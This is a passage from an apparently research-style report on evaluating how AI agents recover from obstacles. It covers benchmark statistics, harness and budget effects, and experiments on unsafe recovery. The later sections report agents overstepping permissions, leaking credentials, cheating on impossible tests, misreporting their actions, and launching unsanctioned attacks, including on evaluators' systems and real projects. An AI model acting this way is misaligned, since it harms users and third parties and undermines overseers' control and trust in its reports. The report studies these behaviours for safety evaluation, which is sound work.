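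ARC Prize tests many models, so a researcher could probably add rows, but the model version and effort level would have to match within each row. AGNI's DeepSeek-V4-Flash and ToolMaze's DeepSeek-V4-Pro are different models. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots each effort level of a model as a separate point. In their main comparison, Singh and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini at high effort but Kimi-2.6 and GPT-OSS-120B at medium, so using ARC scores from a single effort level would mismatch some of the models.

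Even a complete table would be small, with seven rows for AGNI and nine for ToolMaze. The researcher couldn't simply pool the rows, because the two tests score different things and GPT-5.5 is the only model in both.

### Why a correlation could mislead

With seven models, an observed correlation of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.28 to 0.93, so the true relationship could be slightly negative or almost perfect. With nine models, the interval still runs from −0.11 to 0.90. It takes 11 models for the interval around 0.6 to exclude zero.

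Small sets of models have already produced a false pattern in research on agent safety. Models that did well on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents refuse malicious requests, appeared to do badly on R-Judge, another safety test. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that this apparent trade-off disappeared in a panel of 18 models. Factors can also change with the models analyzed. In *BenchScope* (2026), only the first two components of a coding benchmark reappeared when the analysis used different subsets of models.

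Newer models are better at almost everything, so two tests can also correlate strongly just because the models range from old to new. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time horizons, which cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Almost any benchmark would rank models so far apart in the same order.

A partial correlation removes this effect by comparing how far each model's scores lie above or below what its release date predicts. If *A* is the abstraction score, *R* the recovery score and *T* the release date, then

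partial correlation = (*r*(*AR*) − *r*(*AT*) × *r*(*RT*)) ÷ √((1 − *r*(*AT*)²) × (1 − *r*(*RT*)²))

If abstraction and recovery scores correlate at 0.7, and each correlates with release date at 0.8, their partial correlation controlling for release date is (0.7 − 0.64) ÷ 0.36, or about 0.17. Most of the original correlation would then be due to both scores rising with release date.

In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the first factor. Adjusting every benchmark for date lowers that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points. Zhu points out that the adjustment also removes real progress. If newer models recover better because they reason better, controlling for date hides part of the relationship between reasoning and recovery.

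Comparing only models from the same period avoids the trend but leaves less variation to study. If two tests correlate at 0.7 across all models, their expected correlation is only about 0.31 in a group whose puzzle scores vary a third as much. Krakauer found that the first component's share fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024 on. The later group had only four models, so the fall may be due to chance.

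Scores near the bottom or top of a scale have the same effect, but more strongly. Ten entries are tied at the top of ARC-AGI-1, so no recovery score can correlate with puzzle scores among them. Many ToolMaze scores are near the bottom of the scale. With the ordinary prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were one percentage point apart on implicit transient faults, and each score has a margin of error of about two points, so their order could be due to chance.

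When most scores are bunched together, a single outlier can also produce a correlation. Suppose six models score zero on ARC-AGI-3 and recover from 30%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 70% of obstacles, while a seventh scores 60% and recovers from 90%. The correlation is 0.68, even though the puzzle score doesn't distinguish between the first six models. A table combining early and late ARC-AGI-3 results would look much like this, since the leading scores rose from below 1% to 62.7% within six months.

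### What should remain once general capability is fixed

Epoch AI gives two possible explanations for why benchmark scores rise together. In the "deep" case, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves them all. In the "contingent" case, developers work on each ability separately, and scores rise together because customers want all of them. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent case, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

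If the deep explanation is right, puzzle scores should predict recovery reasonably well, and so should most other scores. The AGNI results partly fit this, because agents' scores on the original tasks largely predict their ranking on the changed ones. Under the contingent explanation, recovery could be a partly separate skill. That would explain AGNI's rank reversals and why Zhu and colleagues found that recovery improves more slowly with model size than ordinary success does.

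A researcher could tell these explanations apart by using the partial-correlation formula with a general capability score in place of release date. A third possibility is that recovery draws specifically on the rule-inference ability that puzzles test, for instance when an agent diagnoses a fault. The table shows the correlations expected under each explanation among models of equal general capability.

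| What recovery depends on | Puzzle score and recovery | Two different recovery tests |
|---|---|---|
| General capability only | About zero | About zero |
| General capability and a separate recovery skill | About zero | Positive |
| General capability and rule inference | Positive | Positive |

A positive correlation between puzzle scores and recovery scores would support the rule-inference explanation. But finding no correlation wouldn't show that recovery is a separate skill, because we would expect the same result if recovery depended only on general capability. To show that, the researcher would also need to give the same models two recovery tests and check whether the models that did unexpectedly well on one also did unexpectedly well on the other.

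The capability score has to measure general capability well and exclude both the puzzles and the recovery tests. Suppose puzzles and recovery each correlate with true general capability at 0.8 and have nothing else in common. If a fifth of the variation in the capability score is noise, the partial correlation between puzzles and recovery, controlling for that score, will still be about 0.26. A researcher could easily mistake this for a link that general capability doesn't explain. Even detecting a partial correlation of 0.3 would take about 45 models.

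Training experiments can get around the shortage of models because researchers can change one ability and measure the effect on another. When Singh and colleagues replaced half of Qwen3-8B's ordinary training tasks with changed ones, the model's success improved much more on changed ET-eval tasks than on the original ones. Testing the copies trained with and without changed tasks on the same abstraction puzzles would show whether puzzle scores changed along with recovery.

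## How harness, retries and budgets change the score

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 was either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness. ARC Prize tested the model on the same hidden games with two harnesses. The standard harness keeps only the model's own notes from turn to turn, while the Provider Adapter preserves its private reasoning. The Provider Adapter uses memory features built by the model's developer and summarises the conversation when it gets long (compaction).

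If the model works out that a lever opens a door only from the left, that reasoning is still available on the next turn with the Provider Adapter, but with the standard harness the model has to work it out again unless it wrote it down.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
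| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels. The harnesses differ by 35.9 points when both run at max effort and by 80.5 points when both run at low effort. Effort seems to affect the score a lot with the standard harness and hardly at all with the Provider Adapter, partly because scores there have no room to rise.

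Oddly, Astra did better on the standard harness with no reasoning than with low reasoning effort. This could be chance, since ARC Prize runs each configuration only once. Or a model without private reasoning may do more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness keeps.

The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every level. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it was about 3.7 times as fast and used 49% fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), presumably because the model didn't have to reinterpret the game on every turn.

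OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. With retained reasoning and compaction, it scored 38.3% and used a sixth as many output tokens. The official harness also discarded the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model lost its record of past moves as well as its reasoning. OpenAI did not publish a score for either change alone.

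### Which harness gives the right score

ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different developers under the same conditions. It argues that the harness provides everything needed to solve the games, and that a future general AI should be able to solve them with it. OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings from its own products, because its models are trained with their earlier reasoning available.

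ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet accepts part of OpenAI's argument. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but allows general settings that any customer can use. He concedes this creates "a potential parity issue" between developers, but finds it acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

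Specially built harnesses can produce misleading scores. According to Noqta, ARC Prize found that a harness tuned to particular public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

The Provider Adapter is usually the better condition for predicting how an agent deals with obstacles, because an agent whose login stops working halfway through a job would normally still have its reasoning from the first half. The standard harness partly measures how well an agent decides what to write down, which matters when it hands a job to a fresh copy of itself that has only its notes.

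### One success or every success

The number of attempts can change a score as much as the harness does. pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^k = *p*^*k*

An agent that succeeds on each independent attempt with probability *p* = 0.6 has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (pass@5 = 1 − 0.4⁵), but only an 8% chance of succeeding in all five (pass^5 = 0.6⁵).

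Pass@k is the relevant measure for a harm that needs only one success. An agent trying to break into a server can fail four times and get in on the fifth. The calculation behind pass^k applies to a plan in which every step must succeed. An agent that has to rent a machine, copy itself there, start the copy, keep paying and stay hidden will fail if any of the five steps fails. If each step succeeds 60% of the time, the whole plan succeeds about 8% of the time.

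pass@k can overstate the danger when failed attempts attract attention. If each failure in the break-in has a 30% chance of alerting somebody who then locks the agent out, its chance of getting in within five attempts falls from 99% to 83%.

An agent's average success rate isn't enough to calculate either measure, because tasks differ in difficulty. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They ran each combination of three models, two harnesses and two randomness settings ten times. In one configuration, the model DeepSWE-preview succeeded in 34.4% of attempts.

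| DeepSWE-preview | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Expected if every task had a 34.4% chance | 88% | 0.5% |

Like GPT-5 on METR's tasks, the model solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. Compared with what the simple formula predicts, retrying therefore helped much less and consistent success was much more common.

Bjarnason and colleagues estimate pass@5 and pass^5 from the ten runs of each task by considering every possible choice of five runs. If six of the ten runs succeeded, every choice includes a success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 100%. Only 6 of the 252 choices contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 2.4%. These estimates are rough for a single task, but the errors tend to cancel out over hundreds of tasks.

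They also found that an agent's overall score differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points between the best and worst of ten runs. Setting the model's temperature to zero did not remove the variation. In one pair of such runs, the first 93 tokens were identical, but the model then wrote "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other, which led to different first commands. One run put the new code in the wrong place and failed, while the other succeeded.

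With typical variation, detecting a true difference of two points between two agents takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark for each agent, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36. Noise of this size couldn't explain the gap between Astra's two harnesses, but it could easily explain why high effort beat max effort on the Provider Adapter.

Results on individual tasks vary much more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of professional work in business software, three runs of one model on the same task scored between 0.000 and 0.679, although the software started in the same state each time. A single recovery is therefore weak evidence that an agent can repeat it.

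### Agent design against choice of model

AgentChaos tests whether an agent's design or its model matters more when something breaks. It introduces faults into the model's own replies, which can arrive late, cut short, garbled or not at all. Its 65 configurations cover every combination of six fault types, two parts of the reply and four timing patterns, plus 17 special cases. According to the program's documentation, IntelligentDDS's *AgentChaos*, the developers rebuilt all the agent designs on one framework and left out tasks where no fault occurred.

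AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment* gives the average fall in pass@1, in percentage points, on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

| Design | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Seed-1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapCoder (a pipeline of stages) | 48.6 | 49.3 | 46.5 | 46.8 |
| MAD (agents debate) | 24.2 | 18.3 | 17.7 | 19.1 |
| AutoGen (agents converse) | 19.4 | 21.4 | 15.4 | 20.0 |
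| EvoMAC (agents revise their work repeatedly) | 18.5 | 23.5 | 19.9 | 20.6 |

The page concludes that design determines robustness and that the designs rank in the same order for all four models. Its table contradicts the second claim. MapCoder is the worst with every model, but the order of the other three designs varies. EvoMAC loses the least of the three with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the most with every other model.

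The first claim also depends heavily on MapCoder. Without it, the average loss ranges from 19.1 to 20.6 points across designs and from 17.7 to 21.1 across models, so the choice of model matters slightly more than the choice of design. Design made a larger difference on some other tests. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, AutoGen lost 7.1 points with Claude and MAD lost 20.6.

MapCoder's weakness probably comes from passing each stage's output to the next, so one truncated reply spoils every later stage. Truncation did more damage than any other type of fault, whereas the systems usually detected server errors and timeouts and retried. When faults hit every call, the differences between designs disappeared, since no design can do much without a working model.

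Iannillo and colleagues also suspect that a harness's error handling matters more than model size, though they call their evidence suggestive. The larger of their two models finished 91.1% of its runs under faults and the smaller one 95.6%, but this difference could be due to chance. The harnesses differed in how often the agent gave a plausible answer without properly using its tools, from 4 runs in 150 with one harness to 14 with another. For the second harness, the number was the same with and without faults. A harness that encourages guessing may therefore look more robust than it is.

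### The same error, delivered differently

The position of an error message in the conversation can change what an agent does next. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested this in *Same Error, Different Recovery* on 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, using three kinds of error. The right response was to repeat the call after a temporary failure, correct the call after a fixable mistake, and stop and tell the user after a refusal of access.

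The researchers fixed their plans before collecting data, but publicly registered only the plans for testing smaller models in the second of three studies. Readers have to rely on the researchers' own logs for the rest.

In the first study, six models saw the error where it normally appears, in the tool's output. After a temporary failure, five of them repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. When the researchers moved the error into a note in the user's message and removed the failed call, the same five almost always responded correctly to temporary and fixable errors.

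However, the change made Llama models much worse at stopping. The second study compared three ways of telling Llama-3.3-70B that it had no access.

| What the model saw | Share of cases in which it stopped |
|---|---|
| The failed call and its error, unchanged | 95% |
| A note with guidance, with the failed call removed | 2% |
| The failed call, followed by the note in a new user message | 100% |

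In follow-up tests, a smaller Llama model stopped in 0 of 60 cases even when the note included the instruction "Do not call any tool again". A tester who had seen only the second condition might have concluded that Llama ignores refusals. Other models were much less sensitive to the difference between the two kinds of note, which performed almost equally well on average when the two Llama models were excluded.

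The third study built the notes into the software that runs the model. On explicit errors in ToolMaze, success rose by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones. Qwen3-8B's success on temporary faults rose from 3% to 43%. Another fault test, Loud/Quiet, showed no measurable improvement.

The notes also included instructions on what to do, much as ToolMaze's own warning did, so these gains don't mean that the models had become better at diagnosis. The software often couldn't identify the type of error, and gave correct guidance for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors. A version that was given the type of every fault did better still, by 16.8 points for the smaller models and 18.5 for the larger ones.

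Woo and colleagues also gave two Qwen models coding tasks that required data from a service that refused access. With the notes, the agents reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without them, Qwen3-8B reported it in 67% of runs and Qwen3-32B in 50%, and in the other runs they wrote a file of invented results. The percentages are rough because each model had only six tasks, but the harness can affect whether an agent is honest about an obstacle, as well as whether it gets past one.

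### Budgets that end a run too early

Recovery takes time and tokens. Suppose an agent needs 600,000 tokens for a task when nothing goes wrong and another 500,000 to find and fix a fault. With a limit of one million tokens, it passes the ordinary test but runs out of tokens on the fault test, so it fails just as an agent that never noticed the fault would. A tester who bases the limit on the length of ordinary runs will therefore underestimate agents' ability to recover.

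*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* concludes that testers need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this work with Irregular, a security company. About 8% of AISI's short cybersecurity tasks took agents at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some of these took up to 50 million. The latest models improved further with more than 100 million.

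Raising the budget from one million to 10 million tokens also improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. The Decoder reports a gain of about 22% on difficult academic questions. Raising reasoning effort, a related setting, usually helped but sometimes hurt in AGNI's tests of changed environments.

A measurement can also need a token limit. AISI limits agents to 2.5 million tokens per task when it calculates time horizons for cybersecurity. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* explains that the limit keeps results comparable, and that without it agents succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. Even with the limit, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks, which take a person up to 12 hours. The horizons describe what a model can do with 2.5 million tokens, and someone who paid for more tokens could get it to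 do more.

An agent's score also depends on how its token budget is divided. Ten million tokens could allow one long run or ten fresh attempts of one million each. An agent that can repair its mistakes benefits more from the long run, while one that sometimes gets lucky early benefits more from fresh attempts. Testing the same agent both ways, with the same total number of tokens, would show how much it relies on repairing mistakes and how much on early luck.

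### What a study has to report

A score for recovery is hard to interpret without the following settings:

- **Model and effort.** The exact model version and reasoning effort, including any effort levels that the tester tried but left out.
- **Memory.** What the model can see of its earlier actions and reasoning, and what happens when the conversation gets too long.
- **Tools.** Every tool the agent could use, and whether it could run code or reach the internet.
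- **Errors.** The exact text of the error messages, where the model sees them, and any hint that something may fail.
- **Retries.** Which failures the harness retries by itself, how often, and whether the model sees them. Even ARC Prize's harness asks the model again when a structured reply is invalid.
- **Limits.** The maximum number of tokens, steps, minutes and dollars, and how many runs ended because they reached a limit.
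- **Repetitions.** The number of runs per task, and how much the results varied.

ARC Prize's testing policy covers much of this. The foundation publishes its model configurations, token limits, costs and game replays, labels the harness, and explains why it left out an effort level. It doesn't average over runs, so readers can't tell how much scores vary from one run to the next. The policy caps the cost of each run on the hidden tasks at $10,000, but every Astra result in the table above cost at least $17,000.

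### The strongest setting or the deployed one

Evaluators disagree about whether to measure an agent at its strongest or as people actually use it. The best argument for measuring it at its strongest is that a model's abilities can grow after release without any change to the model. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by changing two settings available to any customer. A developer who had judged the model safe from the first score would have been relying on a weakness of the harness. The search for stronger settings is called elicitation, and AISI published a protocol for elicitation experiments in 2025.

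Testers don't know when they have found the strongest setting. AISI's success rates were still rising at very large budgets, and a harness tuned to one game may be useless on the next. Testing at the strongest setting can also give a wrong picture of how an agent behaves in use. Llama-3.3-70B almost always stopped after a refusal when it got the ordinary error message, but almost never when it got the first kind of note, so its behaviour in one harness is a poor guide to its behaviour in another. To find out how often an agent invents results or ignores a refusal in practice, a tester has to use the same harness, prompts and limits as the agent's users.

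The right harness, budget and number of attempts depend on the claim being tested. A developer who claims that an agent can't get past a certain safeguard should test it with the best available harness, a large budget and many attempts. If the claim is that the agent rarely tries to get past the safeguard, the developer should test the deployed version, and retest it whenever the harness changes. That second result may no longer hold if other people can download the model or build a new harness around it.

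## Experiments on unsafe recovery

An agent that meets an obstacle can recover within bounds, using only routes that the user or operator allows. It can also stop and report the problem, or overstep by trying a route that nobody authorised. If the unauthorised route works, the result is an unsafe recovery, which counts as a success in the recovery rate unless the grader checks for forbidden workarounds.

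Suppose a cautious agent and a reckless agent each meet 100 obstacles, 70 with a permitted way round and 30 without. Both get past 60 of the 70 by permitted means. The cautious agent stops at the other 40. The reckless agent uses forbidden means at 25 of the 30 obstacles with no permitted way round, and succeeds each time.

| | Cautious agent | Reckless agent |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers within bounds | 60 | 60 |
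| Stops and reports | 40 | 15 |
| Oversteps | 0 | 25 |
| Recovery rate if the grader checks only the result | 60% | 85% |

Stopping is plainly right when there is no permitted route. It is often right, too, when the agent can't tell whether somebody created the obstacle on purpose. Suppose that unlocking a read-only directory saves the user ten minutes if the lock is a mistake, but costs her 100 hours (6,000 minutes) if the lock protects important records. If *q* is the probability that the lock is deliberate, unlocking is worthwhile only when

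*q* × 6,000 < (1 − *q*) × 10

which means that *q* must be below about 0.17%. An agent that is 99% sure the lock is a mistake should still ask. However, a test that rewarded only stopping would favour an agent that gives up at the first error, so testers need obstacles with a permitted way round as well as obstacles without one.

### Meltdowns after ordinary errors

Jha and colleagues measured how often agents have "accidental meltdowns", meaning unsafe behavior after an ordinary error when nobody is trying to mislead the agent. Their software runs the agent in an isolated environment and simulates one of seven errors, such as a missing file, a denied permission or a website that blocks further requests. Each error has a control in which the agent gets the same task without the error.

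They tested GPT-5 in four harnesses and seven other models in one or two harnesses each, and ran a small pilot with Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.4-mini then checked the record of each run for 13 kinds of unsafe behaviour, including searching far beyond the task, making false claims, contacting outsiders, weakening security settings and disclosing private data. It also rated the severity of each behaviour and recorded whether the agent had told the user about it.

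Of 2,000 runs with a simulated error, 1,297 (64.9%) included at least one behaviour of medium or high severity, and these runs averaged two such behaviours each. The 406 successful control runs included one medium-severity behaviour in total and none of high severity. This difference is strong evidence that the errors triggered the meltdowns. The agents' final reports left out about half of the medium- and high-severity behaviours.

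In one run, an agent that lacked permission to read a file discovered it had administrator rights. It used them to print a large set of system data, which exposed both the protected value it was looking for and the researchers' OpenAI key. In another, an agent requested a missing dataset and got the code of a web page instead. It analysed the code as if it were the data and reported meaningless findings.

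The harness affected which kind of misbehaviour GPT-5 showed. Codex accounted for 94 of the 110 false or unsupported claims. HAL accounted for 111 of the 192 cases in which an agent contacted outsiders or prepared to. (The email tool was simulated, so the agents' emails reached nobody.)

### What the 64.9% includes

Some of the 13 categories are broad enough to include reasonable behaviour. An agent can receive a medium-severity label for unsafe advice if it stops, explains that it can't read a file, and gives the user a command that would grant access. Unsafe advice made up 42 of the 151 unsafe behaviours that GPT-5 showed after a denied permission. In another scenario, the user asks for a value in a protected file, and telling her the value counts as disclosing private content. Whether the agent overstepped depends on whether her request implied permission to use administrator rights.

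The count also includes behaviours that the agent planned but did not carry out. Multiplying the published rates for each stage suggests that GPT-5 carried out about 45% of its unsafe behaviours in the Claw Code harness and 70% in HAL. An agent that drops a plan has little to report, so the reporting rate is more informative when it covers only the behaviours that agents carried out. The final reports omitted 41% of those behaviours.

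GPT-5's results also differ greatly between errors. The table adds up its medium- and high-severity behaviours across the four harnesses.

| Error | Runs | Unsafe behaviours | Per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected file that needs administrator rights | 72 | 210 | 2.9 |
| Permission denied | 72 | 151 | 2.1 |
| Website refuses further requests | 72 | 141 | 2.0 |
| Missing local file | 72 | 132 | 1.8 |
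| Missing web page | 480 | 464 | 1.0 |
| Missing software package | 72 | 6 | 0.1 |
| Web page lacks some requested details | 72 | 4 | 0.1 |

Jha and colleagues point out that meltdowns occurred with every type of error, but they were rare with the last two, probably because an honest report of failure answers the user's request in these cases. If the user asks whether a script ran, "no, a package is missing" is a complete answer. But if the user asks for an analysis of the data on a web page that is missing, the agent has nothing to deliver. A tester could check this explanation by asking the agent to say whether the page exists and to analyse it only if it does.

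In most of the scenarios, what the user wanted was missing, blocked or required administrator rights, so the agent had no clearly permitted way to get it. The 64.9% figure would probably be lower in everyday use, where many errors have an ordinary fix. Jha and colleagues call their results a lower bound on what can happen in practice. That is reasonable for the variety of unsafe behaviours, but not for how often they occur.

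The controls don't test whether the grader penalises sensible troubleshooting, because nothing in them needs troubleshooting. It would help to add a version of each error that has a permitted fix, such as using a copy of the missing file from a folder the user had mentioned.

Using a language model as the grader seems to be a smaller problem. In a sample of 260 behaviours, human experts agreed with its choice of category for 96.5% and its severity rating for 89.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro regraded 150 of the runs with meltdowns and also found a meltdown in 82% of them. If that rate held for all 1,297, both models would find meltdowns in about 53% of runs, which is still high. But the graders worked from the same definitions, so their agreement doesn't show that the definitions are right.

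### Tasks that nobody can solve honestly

Programming tests can detect some kinds of overstepping without a judge. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) alters coding tasks so that no honest solution can pass. *Truthgate* (2026) describes two ways of doing this. Suppose an agent has to write a function that doubles a number. The "one-off" version changes one test's expected result, so that doubling 3 should give 7. The "conflicting" version contains contradictory tests, so that doubling 3 should give both 6 and 7. An agent that passes must have tampered with the tests or written code that treats them specially.

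*ImpossibleBench* found that leading models frequently cheated on such tasks. The measure is precise and takes few resources, but it covers only one kind of overstepping. An agent that fails a task may still have tried to cheat. In the one-off version, an agent might also interpret the changed test as a correction to the instructions, unless the prompt makes clear which has priority.

It is harder to make a task impossible for an agent with many tools, because if it loses one it may find another. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) therefore identifies a capability the task requires and removes it. It then measures how often agents recognise that the task is impossible and how often they continue anyway. The nine models it tested had limited ability to recognise impossible tasks.

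*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) focuses on what the agent tells the user. In some of its tasks, the agent can't open the type of file the user named, and the paper checks whether the agent switches to another source without saying so. The switch could be a sensible recovery if the agent disclosed it, so a grader has to compare the agent's final report with its actions.

An agent may also overstep because the test gives it no way to stop. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) rules this out by always letting the agent report the problem, send the user a message or end the task. Even so, some agents that had clearly seen the problem invented buttons that weren't on the screen, skipped steps or reported success too early.

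AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a cybersecurity test that couldn't be solved because of a configuration error. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt failed, but it was a far more serious overstep than editing a test file.

### Whether more capable models overstep more

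Jha and colleagues suspect that more capable models are more prone to meltdowns. Five of their 13 behaviours became steadily more common from GPT-4o through GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and also from the smallest version of GPT-5.4 to the largest. If the six models were ordered at random, a given behaviour would fit both patterns with a probability of 1 in 72, so chance is unlikely to explain all five. But the behaviours are related, since an agent that explores more has more opportunities for several of them, and all six models come from OpenAI.

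The five behaviours are also among those that demand the most skill, such as getting round limits on access to a website. Weaker models might be just as willing to overstep but less able to find a way.

*ImpossibleBench* likewise found that stronger models generally cheated more. In its cybersecurity tests, however, AISI found no clear relationship between capability and attempts to cheat, and concluded that the details of a model's training matter a great deal. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.5 at 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 12.6%. GPT-5.4's rate comes from 475 runs and has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the differences between the OpenAI models could be due to chance. AISI's automated monitor may also miss some attempts,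 probably more often when the cheating is cleverer.

In the meltdown experiments, Jha and colleagues ran GPT-5 at four levels of reasoning effort and found no reduction in meltdowns at the higher levels. With 168 runs at each level, they could easily have missed a difference of less than 10 percentage points, but a large benefit seems unlikely.

Instructions to persist may make agents behave less safely. Claude Opus 4.8 had meltdowns in 53 of its 80 pilot runs, about the same rate as the other models, though it was more open about them. Half of the 80 runs used a mode in which the agent keeps working until it reaches the user's goal. Those runs had 52 medium- and high-severity behaviours, compared with 39 in the rest. In one run with this mode, the agent had stopped and recorded that the network was blocking it, but when the mode prompted it to continue, it got round the block.

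### AISI's tests of out-of-scope attacks

AISI's most serious case arose during a routine test in July 2026, described in its *Incident Report* (2026). Seven models made 122 attempts to break into simulated networks and find a protected piece of data. The agents had live internet access so that they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In 10 of the attempts, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

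In the worst sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says it was narrowly avoided in several cases.

Obstacles partly explain why agents went beyond their scope. In some runs, a configuration error led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task otherwise. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed.

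The limits on the agents could have been clearer. OpenAI says that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not. AISI acknowledges that it didn't specifically forbid agents to use the internet for the attack or to deceive people. The software developer Simon Willison finds the result "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet access and the missing filters. Those choices made the actions possible, but they don't explain the differences between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions in its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol took two in its 35, and the other five models took none in their 44.

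Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. The runs therefore weren't independent, and 10 in 122 (8%) isn't a reliable estimate of a general rate. AISI is also unsure how far the agents understood that they were affecting the real world.

AISI followed this with a safer experiment, in which agents could attack only simulated targets. In September, it announced that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra, with its cyber filters off, completed an out-of-scope attack in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote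 the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope. It may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

Unlike the two older models, Astra often asked for permission before attacking. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking for permission and waiting for the answer is a form of stopping. But because the replies never refused permission, the test can't show whether Astra would accept a refusal. AISI could test this by refusing permission in some of the replies.

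OpenAI reached a more favourable conclusion about Astra. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also reports fewer destructive actions and fewer attempts to get round controls in browsing and office work. OpenAI's and AISI's results could both be correct, because ordinary work seldom gives an agent a reason to attack anything, whereas in AISI's test an attack was both useful and possible.

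### Separating ability from propensity

AISI's figures for completed attacks combine how often the agent tries with how often it succeeds:

completed oversteps = attempt rate × success rate per attempt

Very different changes could therefore have produced the rise from 6.3% to 29.2%. The numbers below are invented, except for the completed rates.

| | Attempt rate | Success rate per attempt | Completed |
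|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, if only ability changed | 30% | 21% | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, if only ability changed | 30% | 97% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, if only propensity changed | 7% | 90% | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, if only propensity changed | 32% | 90% | 29.2% |

There is good evidence that ability rose. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a later test in which the attack was the assigned task. Astra broke into a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the agents a better starting position than AISI had intended, but the comparison between the models still holds if both had the same advantage. Propensity may have risen as well. AISI says that Astra completed attacks more often and also engaged more often in a range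 of other unsanctioned activities, such as posting from fake accounts.

To measure ability, a tester should authorise the difficult route and count successes, as AISI did with the company network. To measure propensity, the tester should forbid the same route but leave it usable, and count all attempts, including failed ones. Jha and colleagues already record whether an agent planned, attempted or completed each behaviour. A single score that covers both ability and propensity can vary greatly with how the tester counts cheating, as METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol did.

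Neither the attempt rate nor the success rate is enough on its own to judge the risk. Suppose one agent attempts to overstep at 1% of obstacles and succeeds 90% of the time, while another attempts it at 20% and succeeds 5% of the time. They complete 9 and 10 oversteps per 1,000 obstacles, so they look about equally dangerous. But if a better model raises the second agent's success rate to 90%, it will complete 180. The first agent already succeeds at most attempts, so its risk depends mainly on how often it tries. A new prompt or a mode with instructions to keep going could raise that rate without any improvement in the model.

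## What agents did when they met obstacles in real systems

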